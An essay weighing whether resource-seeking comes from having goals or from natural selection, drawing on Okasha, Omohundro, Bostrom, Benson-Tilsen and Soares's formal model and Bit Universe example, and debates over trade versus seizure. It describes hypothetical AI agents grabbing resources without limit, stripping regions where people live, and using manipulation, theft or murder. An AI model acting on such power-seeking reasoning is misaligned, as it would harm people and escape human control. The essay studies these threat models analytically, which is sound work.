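# Resource-seeking in goal-directed systems: does it come from evolution or from having goals?

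## The question and the terms it needs

Many systems gather more of something than they are currently using. A squirrel buries nuts in autumn and digs them up in winter. A firm saves part of its profits to pay its staff through a bad year. A program computing the digits of pi fills its memory and cannot continue without more. Biologists, economists and AI researchers tend to explain this behaviour with their own example in mind, and it isn't obvious that one explanation covers all three.

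One possible explanation is that the squirrel, the firm and the program each have something to do later and will do it better with a larger stock of resources. If that is the whole explanation, resource-seeking comes from having goals, and anything with a distant enough goal should seek resources. But the squirrel descends from a long line of animals that survived the winter, and the people who run the firm descend from a similar line. The program has no ancestors, and an ordinary program that needs more memory than it has stops with an error message instead of looking for more. So perhaps squirrels and people gather resources because of their evolutionary history, and having a goal is not enough.

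### Resources, goals and thermostats

A resource is anything a system can possess that lets it do more than it otherwise could, such as energy, matter, space, time, money or computing power. Whether something is a resource depends on who holds it. Crude oil is a resource for a firm with a refinery but not for a squirrel. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a philosophical paper on the motives of advanced artificial agents, Bostrom (2012) similarly argues that the value of matter or energy depends on what its holder knows how to make from it. Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and its sources include resources, skill and allies.

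A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi; for that machine, more memory would be an instrumental goal. Money is an instrumental goal for most people but a final goal for a miser. A miser and a careful saver can look alike for years, until more money would no longer help the saver with anything and only the miser keeps accumulating it.

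A goal-directed system is one whose behaviour reliably tends towards some outcome even when circumstances change. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) traces this idea to mid-twentieth-century work on feedback and control, from which Ernest Nagel took two marks of goal-directedness. A system has plasticity if it can reach the outcome by different paths and from different starting points, and persistence if it adjusts internally to stay on course when disturbed. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps its blood at about 90% water.

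A thermostat is a very simple system that meets this definition. It switches the heating on when the room falls below the set temperature and off when the room rises above it. If someone opens a window, it runs the heating for longer. Yet a thermostat gathers nothing. A full oil tank would help keep the house at 20 degrees for the next ten years, but an ordinary thermostat does nothing to fill the tank. It responds only to the present reading, so its time horizon (how far ahead the outcomes lie that affect what a system does now) is practically zero. It also has no means of getting oil. And its goal is satiable, meaning that the system can meet it in full, after which more resources add nothing. Once the room is at 20 degrees, extra heat only makes it too warm. A thermostat with foresight and a way to buy fuel might well stock up, but only with as much as the house will burn. Goal-directedness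 alone therefore does not imply resource-seeking, which has to come from something added to it.

Much of the literature uses "agents" where this definition uses "systems". In Big Biology's *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, a podcast interview, Okasha distinguishes four meanings of "agent". In the least demanding sense, an agent is anything that does something, as opposed to having something happen to it. A rat that moves its own paw to a lever is an agent, but a rat whose paw an experimenter moves is not. AI researchers use "intelligent agent" for anything that senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour accordingly, including a thermostat. For economists, a rational agent is one whose choices are consistent enough that it behaves as if it were maximising a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes. Philosophers usually reserve the word for something that mentally represents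 a goal and acts to achieve it. A claim about what "most agents" would do can therefore be plausible for agents in the philosophers' sense but false for thermostats.

Goal-directedness is hard to define by behaviour, and Okasha thinks that attempts to do so have arguably failed. A marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom from any starting point, but hardly anyone would call that pursuing a goal. Behaviour also rarely singles out one goal. When a squirrel buries nuts in October, its goal could be to have buried nuts, to eat in January, or to leave offspring. This ambiguity is harmless for most purposes, but it matters here because the nuts are an end on the first reading and a means on the others. Okasha suggests looking inside the system for a state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour, but he leaves open whether such states exist in all the cases biologists have had in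 mind. The broad behavioural definition is still the better place to begin, because a narrow one would rule out some comparisons between animals and machines before anyone had made them.

### Planning and selection

A system that does gather may have come to do so in two quite different ways.

A system may seek resources because it plans. A planner represents the outcome it is after, predicts what stands in the way, works out that having more of some resource would help, and tries to get more of it. It can do this even if nothing like it has ever gathered anything before. Company directors who vote to hold more cash after reading a gloomy forecast are planning in this sense.

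Resource-seeking may instead come from natural selection, which is the change in a population that results when inherited differences affect survival and reproduction. Suppose some squirrels inherit a slightly stronger tendency to bury food. More of them survive hard winters, and their young inherit the tendency. After enough generations, nearly every squirrel buries food, though none of them needs to know that winter is coming.

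Biologists distinguish the ultimate explanation of a behaviour (why selection favoured it) from the proximate one (what triggers it in the animal). For example, worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and one could say they do this because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha accepts this as shorthand for the ultimate explanation, but it is wrong as a proximate one. A bee's nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid for it to have wants, and he writes that the bee "does not really want anything". What triggers a behaviour can also differ from what made it advantageous. Freshwater plankton move up and down each day in response to light, but the advantage that made the habit spread was probably something that goes along with light, such as avoiding predators.

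It is hard to tell the routes apart by watching. Portia spiders take detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and they seem to survey the ground before they set off. Okasha cites experiments that found the spider does this without planning, by following a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision that happens to lead it round the obstacle. Scrub jays, which store food, are a harder case. They put off hiding food while other birds are watching and choose places that the others can't see. The psychologists Nicola Clayton, Nathan Emery and Anthony Dickinson argue that only beliefs, desires and memories can account for this. If they are right, an animal can have an inherited tendency to store food and also do some planning about where and when to store it.

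Dickinson has proposed a test that separates habit from pursuit of a goal. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and conditioning then makes that food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, it was acting from habit, but if it stops, it was pressing to get the food. The same logic applies to any hoarding. A planner should stop when the stock is no longer useful, whereas an evolved tendency to hoard may persist. Selection favored gathering under the conditions in which the ancestors lived, and the tendency may not include a check on whether those conditions still hold.

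The word "drive" can refer to any standing tendency to seek something, whether it came from selection or from reasoning, so writers always need to specify which they mean. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro uses it for tendencies that any advanced AI system will have unless something counteracts them. Bostrom avoids using the word this way because nobody would normally say that people have a drive to file their tax returns, though almost everyone has reason to file them.

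The firm could have come to hold a reserve in either way. Its directors may have reasoned that it needed one. Or many firms may once have followed different habits, for no very good reason, and those without reserves may have gone bankrupt. Someone who surveyed the surviving firms would find reserves in both cases.

### Does evolution itself have a goal?

People often say figuratively that evolution "wants" organisms to survive and so gives them an appetite for food and territory. If evolution literally wanted this, resource-seeking in animals would come from a goal after all, namely evolution's.

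Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes two ways of speaking about agency in evolution. One treats an evolved organism as an agent. In the book's cactus example, which Wilson discusses in a review, a biologist may say that the plant has the goal of surviving and that its spines are a strategy against animals that would eat it, though a cactus has no psychology. The other treats selection as the agent, as when popular accounts describe Mother Nature choosing the best traits and discarding the worst. Okasha thinks that talk of organisms as agents is often justified but that talk of selection as an agent tends to mislead. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees because such talk has too often led people to see selection as a process with a goal, though he notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it.

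Okasha seems clearly right on the main point, that selection produces goal-directed systems but is not itself one. Selection acts on differences in survival and reproduction as they occur. It does not favour a trait now because the trait would be invaluable in a thousand generations, and if conditions change, the population does not return to an earlier target. Selection also cannot be treated as a perfect designer. Fitness is the expected contribution of an organism or lineage to later generations, and according to Wilson the book concludes that no theoretical result shows that selection maximises fitness in general; the models in which it does rest on assumptions that often fail. Whether selection favours organisms that gather more therefore has to be established for each species, from how gathering more helps and harms fitness.

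Treating an organism as an agent requires what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, the organism's fitness. Some behavior doesn't meet this condition. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke forages like any other ant, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. This helps the fluke, which needs a sheep to complete its life cycle, but not the ant. Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees, in people as much as in ants, so the condition can't be used to decide exactly when to stop treating something as an agent. That is fair, but what an animal gathers or does may still serve something other than the animal.

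The biologist Andy Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, is impatient with the whole inquiry. He argues that models in every science contain things that don't exist, such as point masses and perfectly straight lines, and are justified by their predictions. He also argues that one can't speak of the best value for a trait without specifying an agent and a goal. For the squirrel, a biologist would work out how many nuts it would store if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, then count how many it actually stores. This procedure is sound even if no squirrel stores the best number. But it can't show that the squirrel has the goal assumed in the model, so it can't settle whether resource-seeking comes from having goals.

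### Useful, pursued, pursued without limit

Arguments about resource-seeking often slide between three claims:

1. Resources would be useful for most goals.
2. Most agents would pursue resources.
3. Most agents would pursue resources without limit.

The claim that resources are useful concerns goals and the world. It can be tested without an agent, by checking whether extra resources make a given goal more likely to be achieved. The claim that agents pursue resources concerns behaviour, and an agent may not pursue a resource that would be useful to it. It may not notice that the resource would help, like the program that halts for lack of memory. It may have no way to get the resource. Getting it may also take more effort than it is worth, or damage something else the agent cares about, as it could if a firm built up reserves by never paying its suppliers. An agent would pursue resources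 without limit only if each additional unit were always worth the effort of getting it. A squirrel that kept burying nuts would eventually spend more energy digging than it could get back from the food.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals. "Have reason to" could mean that pursuing these goals would be useful to the systems, or that the systems are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's definition uses the word "implying" to infer the second from the first, so that because certain things would help with a wide range of goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides this inference into three claims. The last is about pursuit that goes far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is different from pursuit without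 limit, because an agent that wanted only a limited amount of resources could still take everything people need.

There are four competing views of why systems gather resources. The first is that more resources help with almost any goal, so a capable planner has reason to seek them, whatever the planner's origin. The second is that selection favours whatever gathers resources, whether or not it has goals. The third is that acquisitiveness is a trait of evolved creatures, and a system that did not evolve need not share it. The fourth is that whether a system gathers resources, and how much, depends on its goal and on what it must give up to get them.

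## First view: almost any goal is served by more resources

Omohundro set out this view in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper about sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. Its central claim about resources is that all computation and physical action needs space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and that having more of them helps with almost any goal. Arbital's online reference article *Instrumental convergence* uses this claim as its main example. If the claim is right, a system can have a reason to gather resources without having evolved.

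### The chess robot

Omohundro's usual example is a robot that plays chess. In the version he gives in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), its utility function rewards it for winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. More of either would mean more wins, so the robot has reason to get more of both. Because its utility function counts only chess games, nothing in it weighs against breaking into other people's computers or robbing a bank, and Omohundro concludes that the robot would do these things if they led to more wins. Unlike a miser, the robot would want more resources only if they improved its chess.

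The example assumes that the robot reliably picks whatever action serves its goal best. Omohundro defends this assumption in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without improving its position by its own standards. Competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them, but only those that a competitor is currently exploiting. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has reason to remove every inconsistency it can find, as long as the repair doesn't take too many resources. Omohundro thinks such systems will end up acting as if they maximised expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

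Bostrom is more cautious about this step. An agent with incoherent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but an agent that never bets, or never expects to meet such a bookmaker, loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are and saves the effort of correcting them. His caution seems right, but it weakens the argument about resources only slightly, because the robot doesn't have to be perfectly consistent to work out that a faster computer would help.

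Omohundro also argues that a system should acquire resources early. If it acquires a computer today, it can use it for longer than if it had waited a year. It can also claim resources before others do, then keep others from using them. This gives it a reason to look for resources it doesn't yet know about and, since most matter and energy lies outside the Earth, to explore space. If someone else already holds the resources, the options Omohundro lists range from trade to manipulation, theft and murder.

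A system can also do better with the resources it already has. Omohundro's "resource balance principle" is that a system should shift resources among its parts until an extra unit would add the same expected utility in any part. A chess robot that had spent heavily on tutors and little on processors would move money to processors. Such improvements use resources once and bring benefits for as long as the system lasts. The system still has reason to acquire more, because an efficient robot with two computers will usually beat an equally efficient robot with one.

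In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro sums up the argument as a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help you play better, then you should try to get more resources. He says the same reasoning applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria, and he rejects the objection that it holds only for evolved systems. He excepts what he calls "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, which he considers irrelevant to most real systems.

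The conditional is hard to dispute, but its breadth is a little misleading. Bacteria can't plan to get more resources as a company can, so explaining their resource-seeking requires a separate argument based on selection. The conditional also leaves open how often its second clause is true. It is plainly true for the chess robot, because more computation helps in chess and the robot is supposed to win as often as possible.

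### When "it would help" is enough

A strategy can help achieve a goal without being what a capable agent would choose. In Arbital's example, paying someone 20,000 dollars for a plane ticket to San Francisco would get you there, and it beats staying at home, but you would do better to buy a ticket for 400 dollars. To show that agents with many different goals would all adopt a strategy, one has to compare it with the best alternative, not just with doing nothing.

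Resource acquisition does well in this comparison when described broadly. The alternative is to acquire no further resources, and it is hard to think of many ambitious projects for which that would be the best plan. A more specific plan, such as acquiring resources by mining with pickaxes, is much more likely to have a better alternative. The general argument therefore gives less support to more specific predictions about what an agent will gather.

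Arbital also gives a sufficient condition for an agent to use every joule of energy it can reach, which is that for every plan, there is a better plan that uses one more joule. An agent that makes as many paperclips as possible meets this condition if one more joule always means slightly more paperclips. An agent whose only goal is to keep a single button pressed might meet it too, though this is less obvious. It may already have a 99.9% chance of success, but it could raise that chance by building a fortress around the button and storing energy for repairs. The condition is demanding because it must hold even for plans that already use an enormous amount of energy. Goals that stop benefiting from more energy at some point don't meet it, so it supports the strongest claim about resources, that agents would pursue them without limit, only for goals that always benefit from more.

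An agent can seek resources in this way without wanting them for their own sake. People buy plane tickets because they want to travel, not because they like buying tickets. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser wouldn't tear down a working paperclip factory to add the metal to its stock, at least until the factory had made all the paperclips it was going to make. Arbital contrasts this with human curiosity. A pure planner would seek information only when it expected the information to be useful, whereas natural selection made people enjoy finding things out even when they have no use for the answer.

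To see more computing power as useful, a program has to represent that it is a program and that it achieves more on better hardware. Arbital mentions another possibility, in which programmers give a system more computing power, the system does better, and training reinforces whatever behaviour led to the increase. The system would then seek computing power without having worked out why it helps.

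### Bostrom's case for expansion

Bostrom notes that people gather far more than they need to stay alive, some of it for comfort but much of it for status, mates, friends and influence. He thinks it would be a mistake to infer that a machine without these social motives would stop at some modest level, perhaps with enough computers to run its own mind.

He argues that an agent with mature technology could convert basic matter and energy into almost anything it could use. It could run itself faster or for longer, keep backups, or build defences. An agent that cared only about what happened on one planet could still use the rest of the universe. It could build computers elsewhere to plan how best to use that planet, and build fortifications to protect it. These projects could easily consume more material than one planet contains.

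Technology also makes resources easier to get. Bostrom gives the example of von Neumann probes, spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. Once an agent had built and launched one successful probe, that probe's descendants could gradually colonise a large part of the observable universe with no further effort from the agent, provided nobody else was there. If getting more resources took so little effort, they would be worth having even if they did very little good. Bostrom applies this even to an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, which could keep using resources to check its count if it had no better use for them.

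One might expect an agent that discounts the future to stop expanding eventually. It can't expand faster than light, so its resources grow fairly slowly, while exponential discounting makes distant gains shrink very quickly. Bostrom replies that the costs shrink as well. Suppose that sending a probe costs $C$ and brings in resources worth $V$ at about the same time, and that the agent discounts at rate $r$. Seen from today, a probe sent $t$ years from now is worth

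$$(V - C)e^{-rt}.$$

This gets smaller as $t$ grows, but it never changes sign. If the probe is worth sending today, it will be worth sending in a hundred million years. But if the resources arrive $d$ years after the agent sends the probe, the agent has to compare $Ve^{-rd}$ with $C$, and an agent that discounts steeply enough won't send even the first one. Bostrom lists a very high discount rate among the reasons an agent might not develop a technology.

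Bostrom concludes that a very wide range of final goals would give a superintelligent "singleton" a reason to acquire resources without limit. A singleton is an agent with no serious rivals, so it can decide by itself what happens in the world. He adds that acquiring more may not be worth the investment for agents that lack the technology to acquire resources easily or turn them into something useful, or for agents whose competitors are about as powerful as they are. A late starter may find that others have already taken everything within reach. And an agent that doesn't know whether other powerful agents exist faces strategic complications that Bostrom says we don't yet fully understand.

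He also lists reasons why even a singleton might leave a useful technology undeveloped. One of its final values might forbid the technology, it might have made a binding promise, or it might worry that rebels could use the technology against it. Several of these reasons would apply equally to resources. A world government unsure of its stability might not want a large stockpile of weapons that someone else could capture.

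The familiar examples of resource-seeking, such as squirrels and firms, don't meet these conditions. None of them has mature technology, and nearly all have rivals of similar power. Bostrom's argument therefore doesn't show that they should acquire resources without limit. It shows only that extra resources are often useful to them and worth getting when the effort or expense is low enough.

### A model of regions and resources

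Omohundro and Bostrom make the argument in words. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned it into a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, and Omohundro welcomed the model as a great start. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems aren't difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds the argument obvious. The model is useful mainly because it makes clear what the argument has to assume.

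The model divides the universe into $n$ regions. At each time step, region $i$ is in some state $s_i$, and the agent chooses an action for it. The region's current state and the agent's action determine its next state. Regions do not directly affect one another.

The regions are still connected through the agent's resources. At each step, the agent assigns resources from its pool to the regions, with each resource going to at most one region. The resources assigned to a region determine which actions the agent can take there. Each region also has a rule, called the resource transition, that determines which resources the agent gets back after acting. An action may consume the assigned resources, return them unchanged, or produce new ones. The agent can always halt, which requires no resources.

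"Resource" has a very broad meaning in this model. Technology can be a resource, for example, if the agent can turn ore into metal only when it has the right technique. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent space travel in a similar way. The agent's actions have no effect in distant regions until it has obtained and spent the resources needed to reach them.

The agent's utility is a sum over regions:

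$$U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + \dots + U_n(s_n).$$

Utility depends only on the final state. The agent considers every sequence of actions its resources permit and carries out one with the highest total utility. It is indifferent to a region if $U_i$ is constant, meaning the region contributes the same amount whatever state it ends up in. Anything the agent does in such a region is purely instrumental.

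Two features of this set-up favour accumulation, and a squirrel storing food has neither. Unused resources stay in the agent's pool without rotting or needing to be guarded. Only the final state counts, so the agent loses nothing by spending a long time gathering before it does anything else.

### The three theorems

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action null if it yields no new resources. A null action, such as painting a wall, may still be worthwhile for its effect on the region where it takes place. They call a series of actions in one region a cheap lunch if every step returns at least the resources the agent put in and at least one step also yields new ones. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

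The paper's example of a cheap lunch is building solar panels, which uses a lot of energy at first and recovers it later. This fits the definition only if a single time step is long enough to include both the building and the recovery, because the definition doesn't allow even a temporary loss. The theorems are therefore less informative about investments that tie up resources for a while, as most real investments do.

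**Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and some optimal strategy leaves enough resources free for a cheap lunch there. Then some optimal strategy includes a non-null action in the region.

The result depends on the assumption that the lunch uses only resources the agent doesn't need elsewhere. The agent can then add the lunch to its existing plan without changing the rest of the plan, and because it is indifferent to the region, doing so can't lower its utility. The conclusion is weak, because the agent might do equally well by leaving the region alone. A free lunch needs no resources, so it is compatible with any plan, and the result holds for free lunches whatever the agent values in the other regions.

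**Theorem 2.** Let $u$ be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without resources from region $i$. Suppose a better plan $b$ exists for those regions, with utility $U(b) > u$, and a cheap lunch in region $i$ would supply in time the extra resources that $b$ needs. If the agent is indifferent to region $i$, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there.

The proof depends on the assumption that the resources are useful, meaning that they let the agent reach a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could. Let $v$ be the constant amount that region $i$ contributes to the agent's total, and let $u$ be the most the agent can get elsewhere without resources from region $i$. If the agent takes the cheap lunch in region $i$ and follows plan $b$ elsewhere, it gets $U(b) + v$. A strategy with only null actions in region $i$ gets no new resources from that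 region, so its total is at most $u + v$. Since $U(b)$ is greater than $u$, the strategy with the cheap lunch does better, and no strategy with only null actions in region $i$ can be optimal.

**Theorem 3.** Suppose the agent does care about region $i$, but the region's best and worst states differ by only $\Delta$. If $U(b) > u + \Delta$, and the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold, then every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action in that region.

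The added assumption is that the agent gains more elsewhere by taking the resources than it would lose if this left region $i$ in its worst possible state.

Theorems 2 and 3 show that a perfect optimiser takes resources that are sufficiently useful to it. The theorems assume this usefulness, so they don't show that resources are useful for most goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares nevertheless write that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to acquire resources. That may be true, but whether a randomly chosen goal would satisfy the theorems' conditions is a separate mathematical problem.

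The theorems also don't show that the agent takes everything. Before presenting the model, Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they will argue that intelligent rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources", but an agent can satisfy Theorem 2 with a single non-null action, such as taking the one log it needs from a forest.

### The Bit Universe

The paper comes closer to the stronger claim in a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered and no longer usable. At each step the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also flip one bit in each region, from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0, which uses one unit of energy. The agent gives each region a weight and tries to maximize the weighted number of 1s at the end.

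Suppose there are two regions, Home and Away, of three bits each. Home starts as 0 0 0 and has weight 1. Away starts as 1 0 1 and has weight 0, so the agent is indifferent to it. The agent starts with no energy.

If the agent leaves Away alone, it has to get its energy from Home. It can burn one of the three zeros and use the unit of energy to flip another to 1. Burning the last zero would leave it nothing to flip, so it can get at most one 1.

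If the agent burns one bit in Away, it can use the energy to flip one zero at Home. It can then burn one of the two remaining zeros to flip the other, and it finishes with two 1s. If it burns two bits in Away, it can flip two zeros directly, but the third stays at 0, so it still finishes with two 1s. If it burns all three, it can flip every zero at Home and finish with three 1s. So every optimal strategy reduces Away to X X X.

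In general, if Home has $k$ zeros and the agent takes $e$ units of energy from Away, where $e$ is no more than $k$, the agent can create $(k+e)/2$ ones, rounded down. Because of the rounding, one bit in Away may make no difference. Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider an agent that is indifferent to one region, where every region has $m$ bits. They prove that if the other regions have at least $m$ zeros in total, every optimal strategy burns all of the bits in the region the agent is indifferent to, or all but one.

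Their proof starts from the assumption that two unburned bits remain in the ignored region. If there is a zero elsewhere, the agent could have burned one of the two and used the energy to flip the zero to 1. If there are no zeros elsewhere, the agent must have burned at least one bit that it could have turned into a 1. It would have done better to spare that bit and burn one of the two instead, using the other's energy, if necessary, to flip the spared bit to 1. The agent's strategy therefore wasn't optimal in either case.

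The agent strips Away only because it has a use for the energy. If Home had started as 1 1 1, the agent would have gained nothing by burning anything in Away. The requirement of enough zeros elsewhere guarantees that the agent starts far from completing its goal.

The example becomes more interesting if the agent does value Away. Let $w$ be the weight it gives to each 1 there, and keep the same starting bits. Working through the options gives three outcomes, apart from ties at the boundaries:

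| Weight on Away | Away at the end | Number of 1s at Home | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/2 | X X X | 3 | 3 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | 1 X 1 | 2 | 2 + 2*w* |
| More than 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 + 3*w* |

With a low weight, the agent burns everything. With a moderate weight, it keeps the two 1s and burns only the zero, which is worth nothing to it as it stands. With a high weight, when $w$ is more than 1, it takes nothing from Away and brings energy from Home to turn Away's zero into a 1. Theorem 3 doesn't apply to this last case. The best and worst states of Away differ by $3w$, so the theorem guarantees that the agent takes something from Away only when $3 > 1 + 3w$, that is, when $w$ is less than 2/3.

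Away's original pattern, 1 0 1, doesn't survive at any weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask the reader to imagine people living in such a region, with their own preferences about it. They argue that a powerful agent would either use the region up or rearrange it to suit its own values, and that neither is likely to satisfy human preferences, which are complicated and independent of the agent's. This is a fair reading of the Bit Universe, but it depends partly on the agent there being able to value only 1s. In the general model, an agent can rank the states of a region in any order, so one that valued the pattern 1 0 1 highly enough would leave it as it was.

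### Trade instead of seizure

Two earlier writers had argued that powerful agents would have good reasons to behave well. Mark Waser claimed in 2008 that ethics is an "attractor" for intelligent behaviour, roughly a pattern that systems tend to fall into and stay in. The engineer J. Storrs Hall argued in 2007 that powerful AI systems would behave ethically in order to benefit from trade. On this view, cooperation is as much a convergent instrumental goal as resource acquisition. *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, an online post, argues that an agent that behaves ethically and improves its community gets help from others and keeps them from interfering.

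*Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (Waser, 2014) offers human beings as evidence. Waser argues that anyone with adequate foresight will realise that ignoring other people's interests works only for a short time before those people band together against them. Hall's case rests on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still benefits from hiring one, because an hour of the surgeon's time is worth more spent operating than typing.

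A 2009 talk summary on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems, describes powerful entities that make themselves so complicated that rivals waste resources trying to understand and compete with them. Setting a hard problem is easier than solving one (assuming a widely believed but unproven conjecture in computer science), so even a fairly weak entity can make itself hard to attack without using a lot of resources. This gives everyone some reason to prefer peaceful coexistence.

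Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that their agent will trade, but only while trade brings in more resources than force would. They accept that trading may be the easiest way to get resources from people as long as the agent isn't much more powerful than humanity. If it were, and could get far more by rearranging the region where people live, it would do so unless its utility function gave it a reason not to. Arbital applies the same test to the proposal that agents would converge on trading and respecting property rights. That strategy may produce more paperclips than doing nothing, but it should be compared with turning everything, including the people, into machinery for making paperclips.

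The reply is convincing against comparative advantage taken alone, which shows that trading is better than working in isolation, but not that it is better than taking what the other party has. The example of the surgeon who gains by hiring a secretary leaves out what the surgeon could gain by seizing the secretary's house. Waser's threat of pitchforks does address seizure, because it makes seizure riskier. In a 2010 conference paper, Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman objected that an AI might be too powerful for people to threaten. Waser answers that a diverse group will eventually outperform a single immense entity, so sociability wins in the long run whether or not anyone can threaten the AI. But he concedes that a badly designed intelligence could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem.

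Part of the disagreement comes from the word "attractor". On his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben (2008), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel takes Waser's claim to be roughly that social systems without some form of cooperation are unlikely to survive. This claim about societies could be true even if a particular agent, at a particular moment, would gain by taking everything. The theorems concern only what such an agent would do.

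Another objection, made by the physicist Frank Tipler, is that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would simply leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent that can harvest the asteroid belt can harvest the Earth as well, and will do so if the Earth yields more resources than harvesting it uses up. They cite estimates that each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other living matter on it hold around 100 million joules of chemical energy. These figures don't subtract the energy an agent would use to collect it. But people already live on a surplus that they extract from the same land, so it would be surprising if a much more capable agent couldn't extract one too.

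The dispute about trade is over how an agent would get its resources. Hall's traders want resources too, and trade comes first on Omohundro's list of ways to obtain them from others. If Waser and Hall were right, the agents they describe would be less dangerous to everyone else, but their goals would still give them a reason to acquire resources.

### Where the model stops

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is unrealistic. It finds the best possible strategy, which they say amounts to assuming it is more or less omniscient. A real system must rely on approximations and rules of thumb, and may never find the strategy that the theorems describe. They argue that a sufficiently powerful approximate maximiser would very likely strip a region of its resources too, if it could work out how. But the model doesn't show how capable a limited system must be before it would start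 doing this, which one would need to know to apply the model to a particular animal or machine.

The agent also stands outside its universe, so nothing that happens in any region can damage it. This makes it awkward to represent self-preservation or any benefit from thinking faster. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest some workarounds, which they describe as somewhat ad hoc, such as representing death as a state of the world after which the agent's actions have no effect. Without such an addition, the agent can plan as far ahead as it likes, with no risk of dying before it can use what it has gathered.

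The agent also has no real rivals. Other agents can exist in the model only as part of how a region behaves, and the agent must already have some way to predict what they will do. The model can't handle two equally capable agents trying to predict each other. In the Bit Universe, the bits in Away stay where they are until the agent takes them, and no other agent burns them first.

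## Second view: selection favours whatever gathers resources, with or without goals

Resource-seeking can spread through a population without anyone planning it, as it did among the squirrels that inherited a stronger tendency to bury food. On the second view, this is why living things seek resources, and the same would happen to anything else that varies and copies itself.

### What selection requires

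In a 1970 paper, the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions:

1. The members of a population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. These differences are heritable, so parents who leave more offspring tend to have offspring who do the same.

The conditions can be met without goals, genes, cells or life. Any mechanism of inheritance will do as long as offspring resemble their parents. A chain letter can meet all three conditions. People change the wording, some versions get sent on more than others, and each new copy resembles the one before it. A version with instructions to make twenty copies instead of five may therefore become common and use up a great deal of paper and postage, even though the letter has no goals and the people copying it aren't trying to use up these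 resources.

Lewontin was cautious about applying the idea outside biology. In *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, Levins and Lewontin (1983) call Darwin's theory "variational" because a population can change when the proportions of its types shift, even if no individual changes. In a transformational process, the individuals themselves change, as stars do when they age. Levins and Lewontin knew of no variational historical process other than the evolution of living organisms. So anyone who extends the argument to firms or machines has to show that they meet the conditions.

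The conditions also include nothing about resources. The second view needs the further assumption that systems that gather more resources survive or reproduce better because of it.

### A 1% advantage

Small advantages are enough if they last. Suppose that one lineage turns extra resources into growth that is 1% faster per generation than everyone else's. Let $R_t$ be the size of the lineage after $t$ generations, divided by the size of the rest of the population. Then

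$$R_t = R_0 \times 1.01^t.$$

If the lineage starts as one individual in a million, $R_0$ is 1/999,999, and the lineage equals the rest when $1.01^t = 999{,}999$. This gives

$$t = \frac{\ln 999{,}999}{\ln 1.01} \approx 1{,}388,$$

or about 1,390 generations.

| Generation | Lineage's share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 463 | 0.01% |
| 926 | 1% |
| 1,388 | 50% |
| 1,851 | 99% |

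The lineage takes about 1,390 generations to grow to half the population. For the first two-thirds of that time it makes up less than 1%, so an observer could easily miss it. Bacteria that divided every 20 minutes would get through that many generations in under three weeks. People, at 25 years a generation, would need about 35,000 years.

The calculation leaves out luck. A lineage that starts with one individual will probably die out before its advantage matters. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out in 1927 that a new variant with a small advantage $s$ has about a $2s$ chance of establishing itself in a large, stable population, which here is only 2%. The earlier calculation also keeps the advantage fixed at 1%, though it might shrink as gatherers become common and compete with one another for the same food.

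### Lotka: unused energy

The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann remarked that living things compete above all for available energy, meaning energy that can do work. Lotka, in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), turned this into a principle about the direction of evolution.

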